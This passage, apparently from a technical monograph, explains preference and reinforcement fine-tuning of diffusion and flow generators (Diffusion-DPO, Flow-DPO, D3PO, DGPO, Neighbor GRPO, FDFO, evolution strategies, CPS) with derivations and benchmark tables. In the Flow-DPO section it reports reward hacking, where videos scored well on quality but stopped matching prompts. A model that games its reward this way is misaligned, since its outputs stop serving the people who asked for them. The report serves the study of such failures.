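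The derivation starts by considering the whole denoising path instead of the finished picture. The log-ratio of a path is a sum over its steps:

Σ_t log( p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t) / p_ref(x_(t−1) | x_t) )

The KL penalty then applies to paths, so as in DPOK, it can overstate how far the finished pictures have moved.

The exact formula averages over the paths the model could have taken to reach the picture, but sampling those paths is impractical. Diffusion-DPO instead uses paths made by adding noise to the finished picture with the forward process, as *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) notes. The two sets of paths match only if the model exactly reverses the forward process. Otherwise, the result can be too high or too low.

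With forward noising, the log-ratio of a step becomes a difference of denoising errors. Let E_θ(x) be the trained network's squared error in predicting the noise added to x, and let E_ref(x) be the reference network's. The average log-ratio is −λ_t (E_θ(x) − E_ref(x)), where λ_t depends on the noise level.

Adding up all T steps would require evaluating each network T times per picture, so Diffusion-DPO draws one noise level and multiplies the result by T. This moves the average over noise levels outside the logarithm, which overstates the loss by Jensen's inequality because −log logistic is convex. For example, if the scaled margin is 3 at one noise level and −1 at another, the loss at the average margin of 1 is 0.31, but the average of the two losses is 0.68. The approximation therefore favours models with a positive margin at every noise level over models whose margin is positive only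 on average.

Developers also usually treat λ_t as a constant, as *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) notes. This gives nearly clean images less weight than the likelihood bound does. The final loss for a pair is

−log logistic( −B [ (E_θ(x_w) − E_ref(x_w)) − (E_θ(x_l) − E_ref(x_l)) ] )

where B combines β, T and the constant weight. Jensen's inequality alone would make this an upper bound on the path-level DPO loss, but the forward-process substitution removes that guarantee.

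For each pair, the program adds noise to both pictures, runs both networks on each, and compares the four errors. The monograph recommends using the same noise for both pictures to reduce variance, as *V-GRPO* does within a group.

This loss doesn't involve a sampler, so the pairs can come from a deterministic sampler, another model, or a camera. But the network must have a denoising loss or some other stand-in for the likelihood. *D2PO* (2026) has to introduce a tractable stand-in. It freezes the network and trains only the settings of an ODE sampler, namely its noise schedule and the guidance strength at each step. Given the initial noise, the output is a point mass whose likelihood has no usable derivative, so DPO is ill-posed without the stand-in.

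The loss also depends only on the difference between the network's errors on the winner and the loser. If the error rises by 0.02 on the winner and by 0.06 on the loser, the loss falls, even though the network has become worse at denoising both.

### Flow-DPO

*Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Diffusion-DPO's derivation needs a probability distribution for each denoising step, which flow matching's ODE does not provide. The paper converts the ODE into an SDE with the same marginals, as Flow-GRPO does, and derives Diffusion-DPO's loss with velocity errors in place of noise errors. Training never runs the SDE, which is used only to justify the loss.

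Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, derive a similar loss, Flow-DPO, by substituting x_t + (1 − t) v_θ for the noise estimate. The squared error in the noise is then (1 − t)² times the squared error in the velocity, so B becomes proportional to (1 − t)², which falls from 0.81 at t = 0.1 to 0.01 at t = 0.9. Liu and colleagues interpret this factor as the strength of the KL penalty, which would mean that the penalty nearly vanishes at high noise levels and the model overfits the objective there.

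They compared this version with a constant factor on an internal text-to-video model. Their reward model, VideoReward, labelled the training pairs. They had trained it on 182,000 human comparisons of videos, and it matched human choices on about 74 per cent of new pairs, excluding ties. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which VideoReward scored each trained model's video higher than the original model's. The last column is the total score on VBench, a separate benchmark.

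| Method | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match to prompt | VBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 83.2 |
| Fine-tuning on winners | 61.3 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 82.3 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 59.1 | 69.7 | 48.4 | 82.3 |
| Flow-DPO, factor (1 − t)² | 88.4 | 91.2 | 28.1 | 80.9 |
| Flow-DPO, constant factor | 91.0 | 81.0 | 68.3 | 83.4 |

With the derived factor, videos scored well on visual and motion quality but matched their prompts much less often, which Liu and colleagues regard as reward hacking. The constant factor avoided this. As with advantage weighted matching (AWM), the loss worked better when it departed from the formula that motivated it. The win rates probably overstate Flow-DPO's improvement, because VideoReward both labelled the pairs and evaluated the results, and the VBench score hardly changed. However, human evaluators confirmed that it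 improved on the original model.

Flow-DPO can also be unstable. With too much training, video quality fell sharply even as the targeted measures improved, so Liu and colleagues used LoRA to limit the damage. The loss may contribute to this decline because it can fall even when the model gets worse at denoising both videos in a pair.

Li, Xu and colleagues blame a different part of the loss for poor results on images. B is typically very large, around 2,500, so developers have to use learning rates as small as 10⁻⁸. A large B also makes the gradient fade early. If the error falls by 0.0004 on the winner and rises by 0.0004 on the loser, the scaled margin is already 2, and the pair's weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12 of its maximum. This may suit language models, where a clear ranking is enough, but an image model still has fine details to improve. Linear-DPO replaces the logistic weight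 with a clipped straight line that never reaches zero, and slowly updates the reference model toward the trained one. It outperformed earlier Diffusion-DPO variants on two diffusion models and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

### D3PO and the probability of each step

*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduces D3PO, a method that avoids the forward-process approximation. D3PO keeps the noisy images the sampler produces and applies the DPO loss at each step, using the exact Gaussian probability of that step under the trained and reference models. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) identifies this use of the reverse process as the main difference from Diffusion-DPO.

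D3PO therefore needs a noisy sampler, as DDPO does. It works one step at a time, which saves memory. Yang and colleagues estimate that applying DPO to a whole path at once would take more than 100 gigabytes.

People judge only the finished picture, so D3PO assumes that every step towards the preferred picture was better than the corresponding step towards the other. Its theory also uses the average reward a step leads to in place of the actual reward, which is inaccurate while much of the path is still random. Suppose one early step leads to a reward that is 1 higher on average than another's, but later randomness makes the actual difference 4 or −2 with equal probability. The average difference implies that people would prefer its picture 73 per cent of the time, but they would actually prefer it 55 per cent of the time. Training on those choices would suggest a difference of only 0.2, so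 the approximation understates the value of early steps. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the error that shrinks to zero as the later randomness disappears.

In tests on file size and aesthetic quality, D3PO learned only from which of two pictures scored higher, and its results were close to those of DDPO and DPOK, which used the scores themselves. Yang and colleagues also trained on human choices for problems that lacked a reliable automatic score, such as deformed hands and unsafe pictures. To improve how well pictures matched their prompts, they had 16 people compare two pictures for each of 4,000 prompts in each of ten rounds. In the final evaluation, raters preferred D3PO's pictures 55.7 per cent of the time, compared with 18.7 per cent for reward-weighted training and 14.7 per cent for the original model.

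### Offline and online pairs

Offline training uses a fixed set of pairs, while online training labels new pairs sampled from the model as it changes. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats these as two ends of a scale. Semi-online training copies the trained weights to the sampling model every s updates, and training is fully online when s = 1. DPO can run anywhere on this scale, whereas GRPO needs samples from the current policy.

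A fixed dataset may not include the mistakes the model makes now. *V-GRPO* lists distribution shift and limited coverage as the main weaknesses of offline methods. Li and colleagues write in *MixGRPO* that training on winning and losing samples can also gradually move the model away from its original data distribution.

In an appendix to the Flow-GRPO paper, Liu and colleagues compare their method with offline and online Flow-DPO. Each DPO version generated groups of the same size as Flow-GRPO's and paired the best picture with the worst. The online version, which updated its sampling model every 40 steps, did better than the offline version and came second overall, well behind Flow-GRPO, on both human preference scores and GenEval. Training could collapse when β was too small. However, each DPO update used only two of the 24 pictures in a group, so the result does not isolate the effect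 of the policy gradient.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) also found that online DPO worked better than offline DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its win rate against the original model was higher on all five measures, by 2.9 to 19.3 percentage points. Plain fine-tuning on the winners, however, worked much better offline, because the winning pictures in the fixed dataset were generally of higher quality than those the model could generate in a few steps. It also beat offline DPO on four of the five measures. New pairs thus seem to help DPO mainly because they include the model's own mistakes, while fine-tuning on winners alone benefits more from better pictures.

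### Comparing groups instead of pairs

The strongest results for preference methods come from *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025). The paper argues that GRPO succeeds because it compares samples within a group, not because it uses a policy gradient. Its method, DGPO, generates a group of pictures with an ODE sampler and computes their advantages as GRPO does. It then trains the model to prefer the above-average pictures to the rest, weighting each picture by the size of its advantage. The above-average pictures have the same total weight as the rest, so the unknown Z still cancels.

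The table compares DGPO with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Each row is a separate training run with that measure as the reward.

| Reward | Before training | Flow-GRPO | DGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 | 23.89 |

DGPO trained about 20 times as fast as Flow-GRPO and scored slightly higher on image-quality measures outside the training reward. In tests on text rendering, DGPO learned faster and reached a better final result with samples from an ODE sampler than with samples from an SDE sampler. Online DGPO beat offline DGPO, and DGPO beat Diffusion-DPO in both settings. DGPO skips the lowest noise levels in training because the samples came from only a few denoising steps and were blurry. Without this precaution, the trained model copied the blur.

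Liu and colleagues, in their survey of GRPO methods, describe DGPO as completely abandoning the policy-gradient framework. Its gradient is less of a departure than that suggests. If L_θ(x_i) is the denoising loss on picture i and A_i its advantage, the gradient is

c Σ_i A_i ∇L_θ(x_i)

where c is a single positive number for the whole group that shrinks as the model learns to separate good pictures from bad ones. Apart from c and the weighting of noise levels, this is AWM's update without its KL penalty. DGPO's advantage over Flow-GRPO is therefore also evidence for replacing the likelihood with the denoising loss.

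### Cost, stability and the missing reward model

Advocates of preference training point out that it takes little compute. Offline Diffusion-DPO needs four network evaluations per pair at each update, two of them with gradients. Flow-GRPO needs at least 240 evaluations per prompt just to generate 24 pictures in 10 steps. Online preference training loses most of this advantage because it also has to generate new pictures.

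The evidence that learning from preference pairs is stable is stronger for language models than for image and video models. Rafailov and colleagues needed to do little tuning, but the tiny learning rates in Diffusion-DPO and the loss of quality in Flow-DPO suggest that denoising models are less stable to train this way.

Training directly on human choices also avoids the errors of a reward model. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) counts this as an advantage, but notes that direct training needs human comparisons, whereas a reward model can score outputs for new prompts and be reused over several rounds of training. Human feedback can be simpler than comparisons, since Diffusion-KTO, a related method, learns from ratings of single images as good or bad. However, many DPO experiments use a reward model to choose the winner of each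 pair, so the generator could still learn the reward model's mistakes. This applies to Flow-DPO's training pairs and to the comparisons of DPO with Flow-GRPO and DGPO.

Developers of large models have combined these approaches. *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025) applies DPO with human feedback to a video model and finds that it improves visual quality. It also proposes training a reward model and updating it periodically with new human labels, so that it stays current as the generator changes. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes an image model trained with DPO on general-purpose prompts and with GRPO on a small set of prompts for rendering Chinese and English text, a known weakness of diffusion models.

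## The case for perturbing the generator and comparing results

DGPO showed that a generator can learn from pictures that differ only in their starting noise. Some researchers go further, accepting that exploration needs variation somewhere but arguing that the model itself doesn't have to be a stochastic policy with a density. A developer can perturb the starting noise, the sampling path or the network's weights, compare the rewards of the results, and move the model towards the perturbations that scored higher, while the generator that users run can stay deterministic.

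### Nearby starting noises

He, Feng and colleagues (2025) note in *Neighbor GRPO* that Flow-GRPO's updates in effect adjust distances, moving each step closer to the noisy samples that earned a high reward and further from the others. If the updates work through these distances, the samples need not come from an SDE.

Their method draws one noise array n for each prompt and a fresh array δ_i for each of the G pictures, and mixes them:

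x_1^(i) = √(1 − s²) n + s δ_i

The squares of the two weights add up to one, so every mixture is still standard Gaussian noise, as the generator requires. At s = 0.3 any two starting noises have a correlation of 0.91, and at s = 1 they are independent. The ODE sampler turns the starting noises into neighbouring paths, and advantages are computed from the rewards of the finished pictures, as in GRPO.

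He and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS-v2.1 and reached scores of 0.357 at s = 0.1, 0.379 at s = 0.5 and 0.364 at s = 1. They recommend s = 0.3, which scored slightly lower than s = 0.5, at 0.375, but did better on two of three measures outside the training reward.

GRPO also needs a policy. Let y_i be picture i at some noise level on its way to completion. The program picks one picture as the anchor, goes back to its previous noise level and repeats the step with the current network, which gives y_θ. The policy is then a softmax over squared distances:

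π_θ(i) = exp(−‖y_i − y_θ‖²) / Σ_k exp(−‖y_k − y_θ‖²)

He and colleagues interpret this as the probability that the anchor's path leaps to path i, although no leap takes place. The policy exists only during training, where it supplies the ratios for GRPO's clipped objective.

Only y_θ depends on the current weights, so one forward and backward pass through the network is enough for the whole group. Flow-GRPO needs a pass for each picture, or 12 times as many for a group of 12. The reported runs used 4 or 12 anchors, which gave up part of this advantage. Two anchors already reached 0.370 on HPS-v2.1, compared with 0.379 for four.

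Since sampling needs no added noise, the program can generate pictures with DPM++, a high-order solver that uses results from earlier steps to take longer ones. The training step uses a simpler solver, which may reach a slightly different point, so the ratios may not equal 1 even before the first update. The table shows the resources needed to train FLUX with groups of 12.

| Method | Sampling steps | Anchors | Noise levels trained | Training passes per picture | Seconds per iteration |
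|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO | 25 | every picture | 14 | 14 | 238 |
| Neighbor GRPO | 25 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 142 |
| Neighbor GRPO | 16 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 106 |
| Neighbor GRPO | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1.33 | 45 |

Much of the saving comes from training at fewer noise levels, which other methods could also do. The anchors reduce the number of passes from 4 to 1.33.

A last adjustment reduces the weight of groups in which no picture stands out. GRPO scales every group's advantages to the same overall size. Neighbor GRPO can instead divide them by (Σ|A_k|^p)^(1/p) with p = 0.8, which gives more weight to groups where a few pictures are clearly better or worse than the rest. In a group of 12, one outstanding picture among 11 equal ones gives the group about twice the weight of an even split between good and bad.

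### Whether the invented policy is a likelihood

The softmax is a probability distribution over the G candidates, but the program generated the candidates by perturbing the starting noise, not by sampling from that distribution. The objective also weights them all equally. The ratio therefore does not correct for samples from an older policy, which is its usual purpose.

He and colleagues justify the formula by imagining that each path makes a small Gaussian jump. Bayes' rule then gives the softmax as the probability that a given image jumped from candidate i, and the marginal distribution stays the same as the jumps shrink to zero. Their formula uses a fixed jump size, which they defend by arguing that the distances between candidates are large. But large distances mean that the policy almost never moves to another candidate. At a squared distance of 20, the probability is about two in a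 billion. A program that actually sampled from this policy would nearly always get the anchor back and have nothing to compare it with.

The gradient explains why the method can work anyway. When the ratios equal 1, the gradient of the objective is

Σ_i A_i ∇log π_θ(i) = 2 (∂y_θ/∂θ)ᵀ Σ_i A_i y_i

The softmax's denominator and y_θ each contribute the same amount for every candidate, and the advantages add up to zero, so both terms cancel. The remaining term moves the anchor along the advantage-weighted sum of the partly denoised pictures. With two candidates, this is the direction from the worse one to the better one. DiffusionART uses much the same direction but computes it from finished pictures. The invented policy affects the size of later updates through clipping, but the learning signal comes from comparing neighbours.

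### A policy over the starting noise

Neighbor GRPO leaves the distribution of the starting noise alone and trains the generator. The reverse is also possible. A developer can freeze the generator g and train a small second network, with parameters φ, that chooses the starting noise for each prompt. If this network outputs the mean of a Gaussian, its likelihood is exact, and the ordinary score-function formula applies:

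∇J = E[ R(g(x_1)) ∇_φ log π_φ(x_1) ]

The frozen generator becomes part of the environment that turns an action into a reward. It needs no density or derivative and can use any sampler.

A noise policy avoids the difficulty with ODE samplers raised in the discussion of Adjoint Matching. If noise A always leads to a dull picture and noise B to a good one, the policy can sample B more often and reach the target of 80 per cent. The penalty is also easy to compute. For a Gaussian with mean m and unit variance, it is ‖m‖²/2, and the KL divergence between the resulting distributions of pictures can't exceed it.

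The noise policy is limited to outputs the generator can already make. For example, it can't produce an image of four giraffes if no starting noise leads to one. For an image model, the action is also as large as the image representation, so the score-function estimate has high variance. Robot movements involve far fewer numbers, so they suit this approach better. Zhang and colleagues' method for simulated robots avoids the first limit because it also retrains the sampler.

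### Two nearby pictures

Finite difference flow optimization (FDFO), which McAllister and colleagues developed at UC Berkeley and NVIDIA, perturbs the sampling path. For each prompt, it generates two pictures from the same starting noise. At each step, the sampler overshoots to a slightly lower noise level than planned, then adds enough fresh noise to return to the planned level. The two pictures usually share a layout but differ in details, such as the position or presence of an object.

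Let Δx be the second picture minus the first, and ΔR the difference between their rewards. The product ΔR Δx points from the worse picture to the better one whichever comes first, because swapping them flips the sign of both factors. FDFO shifts the velocities at every step of both paths in this direction. Flow-GRPO reinforces the separate random noise at each step, so many of its individual updates point the wrong way and only their average is useful.

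For small differences, ΔR is approximately ∇R·Δx, and the average of the product is

E[ΔR Δx] ≈ E[Δx Δxᵀ] ∇R

If the differences are isotropic, meaning equally large in all directions and uncorrelated, the matrix E[Δx Δxᵀ] is a multiple of the identity and the average update points along the reward gradient. Suppose a picture has two coordinates and the gradient is (2, 0). A difference of (1, 1) changes the reward by 2 and gives an update of (2, 2). A difference of (1, −1) also changes the reward by 2 and gives an update of (2, −2). Each update is 45 degrees away from the gradient, but their average is (2, 0), the gradient itself.

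The reward does not need to have a gradient. Suppose the prompt specifies four giraffes, and one picture in the pair has four while the other has five. With a counting reward, ΔR is 0.25 and Δx contains the change that removes the extra giraffe. In effect, FDFO follows the gradient of a smoothed reward, averaged over nearby pictures.

FDFO needs no probability for the noise it adds. It does reuse each batch for several updates, and limits them with a stand-in for the likelihood ratio:

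exp( ‖v_target − v_old‖² − ‖v_target − v_θ‖² )

where v_target is the old velocity shifted in the direction of improvement. As in Neighbor GRPO, a distance takes the place of a log-probability.

### How the flow carries a change forward

The direction ΔR Δx describes a change to the finished picture, but FDFO applies it to noisy images much earlier. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change at some step into the resulting change in the finished picture. The update helps if

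∇R · (J ΔR Δx) ≥ 0

The flow shapes real differences, so they are not isotropic either. If a perturbation of variance σ² enters at that step, the average of ΔR Δx is approximately σ² J Jᵀ times the smoothed reward gradient. McAllister and colleagues show that the condition then holds on average if the smoothed and true gradients are close and J is positive semidefinite, meaning that the flow never turns a change by more than 90 degrees.

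A flow could break this assumption. If the remaining steps inverted every colour, brightening the noisy image would darken the result, and FDFO would train in the wrong direction. In practice, people who edit pictures with diffusion models rely on the assumption holding, for instance when they add a green blob to a noisy image and let the model turn it into a tree. The maps that diffusion flows produce also resemble optimal transport maps, which satisfy the assumption, although the match is not exact.

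The experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium give the assumption some support. After 200 rounds of training, FDFO scored 82.1 on a test of how well pictures match their prompts. Replacing ΔR Δx with the true gradient of the reward models gave 81.5. Carrying that gradient back through the sampling steps, which accounts for J, gave only 66.7. Raw reward gradients can point towards flaws in the reward model, so following them more exactly does not always improve results.

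McAllister and colleagues also tried perturbing only the starting noise. The pictures lost detail and looked like watercolours, but giving more weight to the noisiest steps in training helped considerably. Adding a small, constant amount of noise along the whole path worked best overall. One of the two pictures can come from a noiseless sampler with little loss in the final score.

The method needs only two pictures per prompt, so a person can supply the reward directly. One of the researchers compared 3,200 pairs in about four hours while the model trained. The training used no reward model and no dataset of earlier preferences.

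### Perturbing the weights

Evolution strategies get their variation from random noise in the network's weights. The algorithm makes N copies of a model, adds different noise to each, measures their rewards, and moves the original's weights towards those of the copies with the highest rewards.

Let R(θ) be the average reward of a model with weights θ on a batch of prompts. Evolution strategies maximize a smoothed version:

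J(θ) = E[ R(θ + σε) ]

where ε is standard Gaussian noise with one number per weight. The perturbed weights w = θ + σε follow a Gaussian centred on θ, so the gradient of their log-density with respect to θ is (w − θ)/σ², or ε/σ. Putting this into the score-function formula gives

∇J = (1/σ) E[ ε R(θ + σε) ]

Perturbing the generator and comparing results is a policy gradient method in which the action is a complete set of weights. The developer chooses the distribution the weights are drawn from, so their density is known whatever the network does with them. The network can therefore be deterministic and doesn't need a random input.

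Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied this to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used the update

θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ_i Z_i ε_i

where α is the step size and Z_i is the reward of copy i, standardized within the population as in GRPO. The program stores only the random seeds and regenerates the noise when it needs it. Each copy always chose its top-scoring token, so all the variation came from the weights. The experiment therefore tests the training of a deterministic generator, even though a language model could have sampled its tokens.

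The task was Countdown, in which the model must use arithmetic to reach a target value from given numbers. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with a population of 30 for evolution strategies and groups of 30 for GRPO.

| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
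| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The smallest model almost never solved a problem, so sampling tokens gave PPO and GRPO little to reinforce. Changing its weights produced new behaviour to select from.

Other comparisons are closer. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a newer 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown. It reached 75.1 per cent accuracy with 100 updates of evolution strategies, 78.6 per cent with 300, and 74.5 per cent with GRPO. On three other tasks, 300 updates of evolution strategies beat GRPO by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points.

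### Larger populations

Giving each copy its own full set of perturbed weights wastes memory and time. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds the perturbation of each weight matrix from two thin matrices. In the simplest case, rank one, these are two vectors, so a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 random numbers per copy instead of 16.8 million. All copies share the multiplication by the original weights, and each adds a correction that takes little compute. The sum of the perturbations over many copies can still change a matrix in every direction.

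For large populations, this sped up the training of billion-parameter models about a hundredfold. Sarkar and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter recurrent language model on mathematics problems for 12 hours on 32 GPUs. Its accuracy rose from 13 to 30 per cent on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school competition, and from 7 to 33 per cent on the 2025 edition. On another competition it rose only from 11 to 13 per cent.

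They also trained a small language model from scratch using only integer arithmetic, which ordinary backpropagation can't handle. With a population of about a million, the model predicted text better than a conventional model of similar size trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step, but training took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

EGGROLL tests each perturbation twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) reduces the computation per perturbation by testing each one once and using the average reward of the other copies as a baseline. In the same running time, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 80.0 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 65.9 per cent using the original method.

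### Why billions of weights are not hopeless

The standard objection to evolution strategies is variance. For a reward that is linear in the weights, Kaya and Hashemi calculate that the variance of EGGROLL's estimate for an m × n matrix is

( mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r ) / N

times the squared length of the true gradient, where r is the rank of the perturbations. The leading part, mn + 1, is the same d + 1 as in the earlier example of a policy gradient with d numbers. Using rank one instead of full Gaussian noise adds only 0.1 per cent for a matrix of width 4,096. Dividing by N is the only relief, and no practical N comes near the number of weights.

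In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate that, in the linear case, an update to d weights with a population of N moves an average distance of α along the gradient, regardless of N, and about α√(d/N) in unrelated directions. With 7 billion weights and a population of 30, that is roughly 15,000 units in unrelated directions for each unit along the gradient. *Hyper-ES* (2026) concludes from the same geometry that direct evolution strategies are ineffective and unstable for large language models, and proposes searching a small space built from known descent directions.

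But irrelevant movement does harm only if the reward is sensitive to it. Suppose the reward curves downwards by h_j in direction j. The expected change from one update is then approximately

α‖∇R‖ − (α²/2N) Σ_j h_j

The number of weights matters only through its effect on the reward's total curvature. If the reward is nearly flat in most directions, as it seems to be for pretrained language models, billions of extra weights add little to that total.

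When Dailey and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, the original model kept improving even after practically every perturbed copy was worse than it. The same formula explains why. A copy loses an average of (σ²/2) Σ h_j to curvature, which is 120 times the loss from an update with their settings of σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005 and N = 30. Comparing copies still works because random perturbations in so many dimensions have almost the same length, so all copies lose about the same amount to curvature, and subtracting the mean removes this shared loss.

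Smaller perturbations produced copies that sometimes beat the original, but training was slower because the differences in reward were too small compared with the measurement error. The same happened with small noise in the one-dimensional policy gradient. Moving towards only the best of the 30 copies also worked, but less well than moving towards the weighted average.

Two other findings suggest that the shape of the reward matters more than the number of weights. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 0.5-billion-parameter model needed a population of at least 32 to keep improving on GSM8K, while models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did about as well with 16. The variance formula alone would predict that larger models need larger populations. When Kaya and Hashemi halved the error of the update for the same number of evaluations, accuracy hardly changed.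 Their faster progress came from fitting in more updates. Pretraining is probably responsible for much of the favourable shape, since Sarkar and colleagues found that training from scratch required large populations.

The warning about instability has more support. Irrelevant movement of the weights accumulates like a random walk, and Hoy and colleagues derive a length of α√(dT/N) after T updates, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of copies. For their model, with d = 4 billion, α = 0.00075 and N = 30, this gives 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0, about 90 times as far as GRPO moved the weights. After training on four tasks in turn, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, whereas with GRPO it rose to 78.3 per cent. Its ability to follow instructions improved slightly, however. Using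 more copies would reduce the drift, but halving it takes four times as many.

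## What the added noise costs in fidelity

Flow-GRPO and its many successors make the sampler stochastic, while evolution strategies leave it unchanged. Flow-GRPO's SDE sampler has the same marginal distributions as the original ODE sampler only if the score is exact and the steps are infinitely small. Liu and colleagues call the two samplers equivalent because of these matching marginals, but Flow-GRPO trains with ten steps and changes the network that supplies the score.

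### Noise left in the picture

Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, calculate how noisy an image is after one step of the SDE sampler. The network's velocity gives an estimate of the noise, n_θ, and an estimate of the clean image, x̂_0 = x_t − t v_θ. Let t' = t − Δt be the next noise level. An ODE step produces (1 − t') x̂_0 + t' n_θ, which is the mixture that the schedule calls for. Flow-GRPO's step produces

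(1 − t') x̂_0 + ( t' − σ_t²Δt/(2t) ) n_θ + σ_t √Δt ε

The old noise n_θ and the fresh noise ε are independent, so their variances add. The total noise level is

√( (t − Δt − σ_t²Δt/(2t))² + σ_t²Δt )

Multiplying out the square gives

√( t'² + σ_t²Δt²/t + (σ_t²Δt/(2t))² )

This is larger than t' whenever the sampler adds any noise at all.

With Flow-GRPO's setting of a = 0.7, σ_t² is 0.49 at t = 0.5. In a step of 0.1 from there, the sampler reduces the standard deviation of the old noise from 0.400 to 0.351 and adds fresh noise with a variance of 0.049. The total standard deviation is √(0.351² + 0.049) ≈ 0.415, about 4 per cent above the scheduled 0.400. To match the schedule, the sampler would have had to reduce the old noise by 0.067 instead of 0.049. With a step of 0.01, the excess is only about 0.03 per cent.

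The table shows the noise level after single steps of 0.1. DanceGRPO uses the same update rule with a constant σ of 0.3.

| Step | Scheduled | Flow-GRPO | DanceGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.865 | 0.801 |
| 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.415 | 0.402 |
| 0.1 to 0 | 0 | 0.079 | 0.105 |

The error in the last step affects the finished picture most, because no later step can remove it. With a noisy last step, Flow-GRPO's pictures keep about 8 per cent of the noise they started from, and DanceGRPO's keep more.

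Excess noise also builds up over successive steps. Suppose the training data consisted of a single picture, so that the network always predicted the clean image correctly. Starting with the right amount of noise at t = 0.9, Flow-GRPO's sampler would reach t = 0.4 with a noise level of 0.447, an excess three times as large as that from a single step. Wang and Yu warn that a real network can also predict a wrong velocity, because its input is noisier than the stated time implies and therefore unfamiliar. In the FDFO paper, McAllister and colleagues identify the same mismatch and add that some steps inject too much noise because the sampler does not scale it to the noise already in the image.

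### Training on poor pictures

In an appendix to the Flow-GRPO paper, Liu and colleagues compare training images from the ODE and SDE samplers. With 40 steps, the two look the same. The colour shifts and blur appear only with the shorter SDE schedules of 10 and 5 steps. The formula fits this pattern. For a = 0.7 and equal steps, the noise left after the last step is 0.019 with 40 steps, 0.079 with 10 and 0.168 with 5. But the comparison doesn't include ODE images with 10 or 5 steps, so some of the damage may come from the short schedule rather than the added noise.

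Liu and colleagues consider such pictures good enough because GRPO needs only relative rewards. Training with 10 steps matched the final reward of training with 40.

The argument is weaker for rewards that are sensitive to noise. An object detector can count giraffes in a slightly grainy picture, but an aesthetic model's score may depend more on the grain than on the composition. Each picture also has its own random grain, so the effect on the reward can vary within a group.

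An FDFO experiment suggests that the sampler matters even with 40 steps. McAllister and colleagues kept Flow-GRPO's training method but replaced its sampler with FDFO's, which returns to the planned noise level after each step. After 200 rounds of training, the model scored 76.7 with FDFO's sampler and 71.1 with the original on a test of how well pictures match their prompts. The best scores during training were 82.9 and 79.6. They tuned the amount of noise separately for each sampler, and FDFO's also distributes it differently over the steps, so cleaner pictures may explain only part of the gain.

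### A step with the right amount of noise

Wang and Yu's remedy, coefficients-preserving sampling (CPS), chooses the amounts of old and fresh noise so that their squares add up to t'²:

x_(t') = (1 − t') x̂_0 + t' cos(ηπ/2) n_θ + t' sin(ηπ/2) ε

The setting η ranges from 0, which gives the ODE sampler, to 1, which replaces all the old noise. The idea comes from DDIM, an older sampler for diffusion models that can also add noise without changing the total noise level. In the last step t' is 0, so the sampler returns its predicted clean image with no noise left in it.

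A last step without noise has no usable likelihood, and the ratio formula would divide by zero. Wang and Yu therefore drop the division by the noise variance at every step and use

log p = −‖x − μ_θ‖²

CPS uses a squared distance in place of the log-probability, as Neighbor GRPO does. Because this omits the division by the noise variance, noisier steps get more weight than they would under the true likelihood. CPS did not converge when Wang and Yu kept the division. Removing it from Flow-GRPO sped up learning at first but left the final result about the same, so this change alone probably doesn't explain CPS's higher rewards.

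CPS also differs from the SDE in how much noise it adds over a whole run. An SDE adds less noise per step when the steps are smaller, but CPS replaces the same share of the noise regardless of step size. Wang and Yu describe a version in which the share shrinks with the step size, and prove that Flow-GRPO's step is a first-order approximation to that version. The approximation is good with the 1,000 steps of early diffusion models but poor with fewer than 20.

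They suggest that developers who need a true SDE make σ_t proportional to the next noise level, σ_t = η(t − Δt). With η = 1 and a step of 0.1, the noise level is only about 0.1 per cent too high, and the last step adds no noise.

### Clean pictures from the wrong distribution

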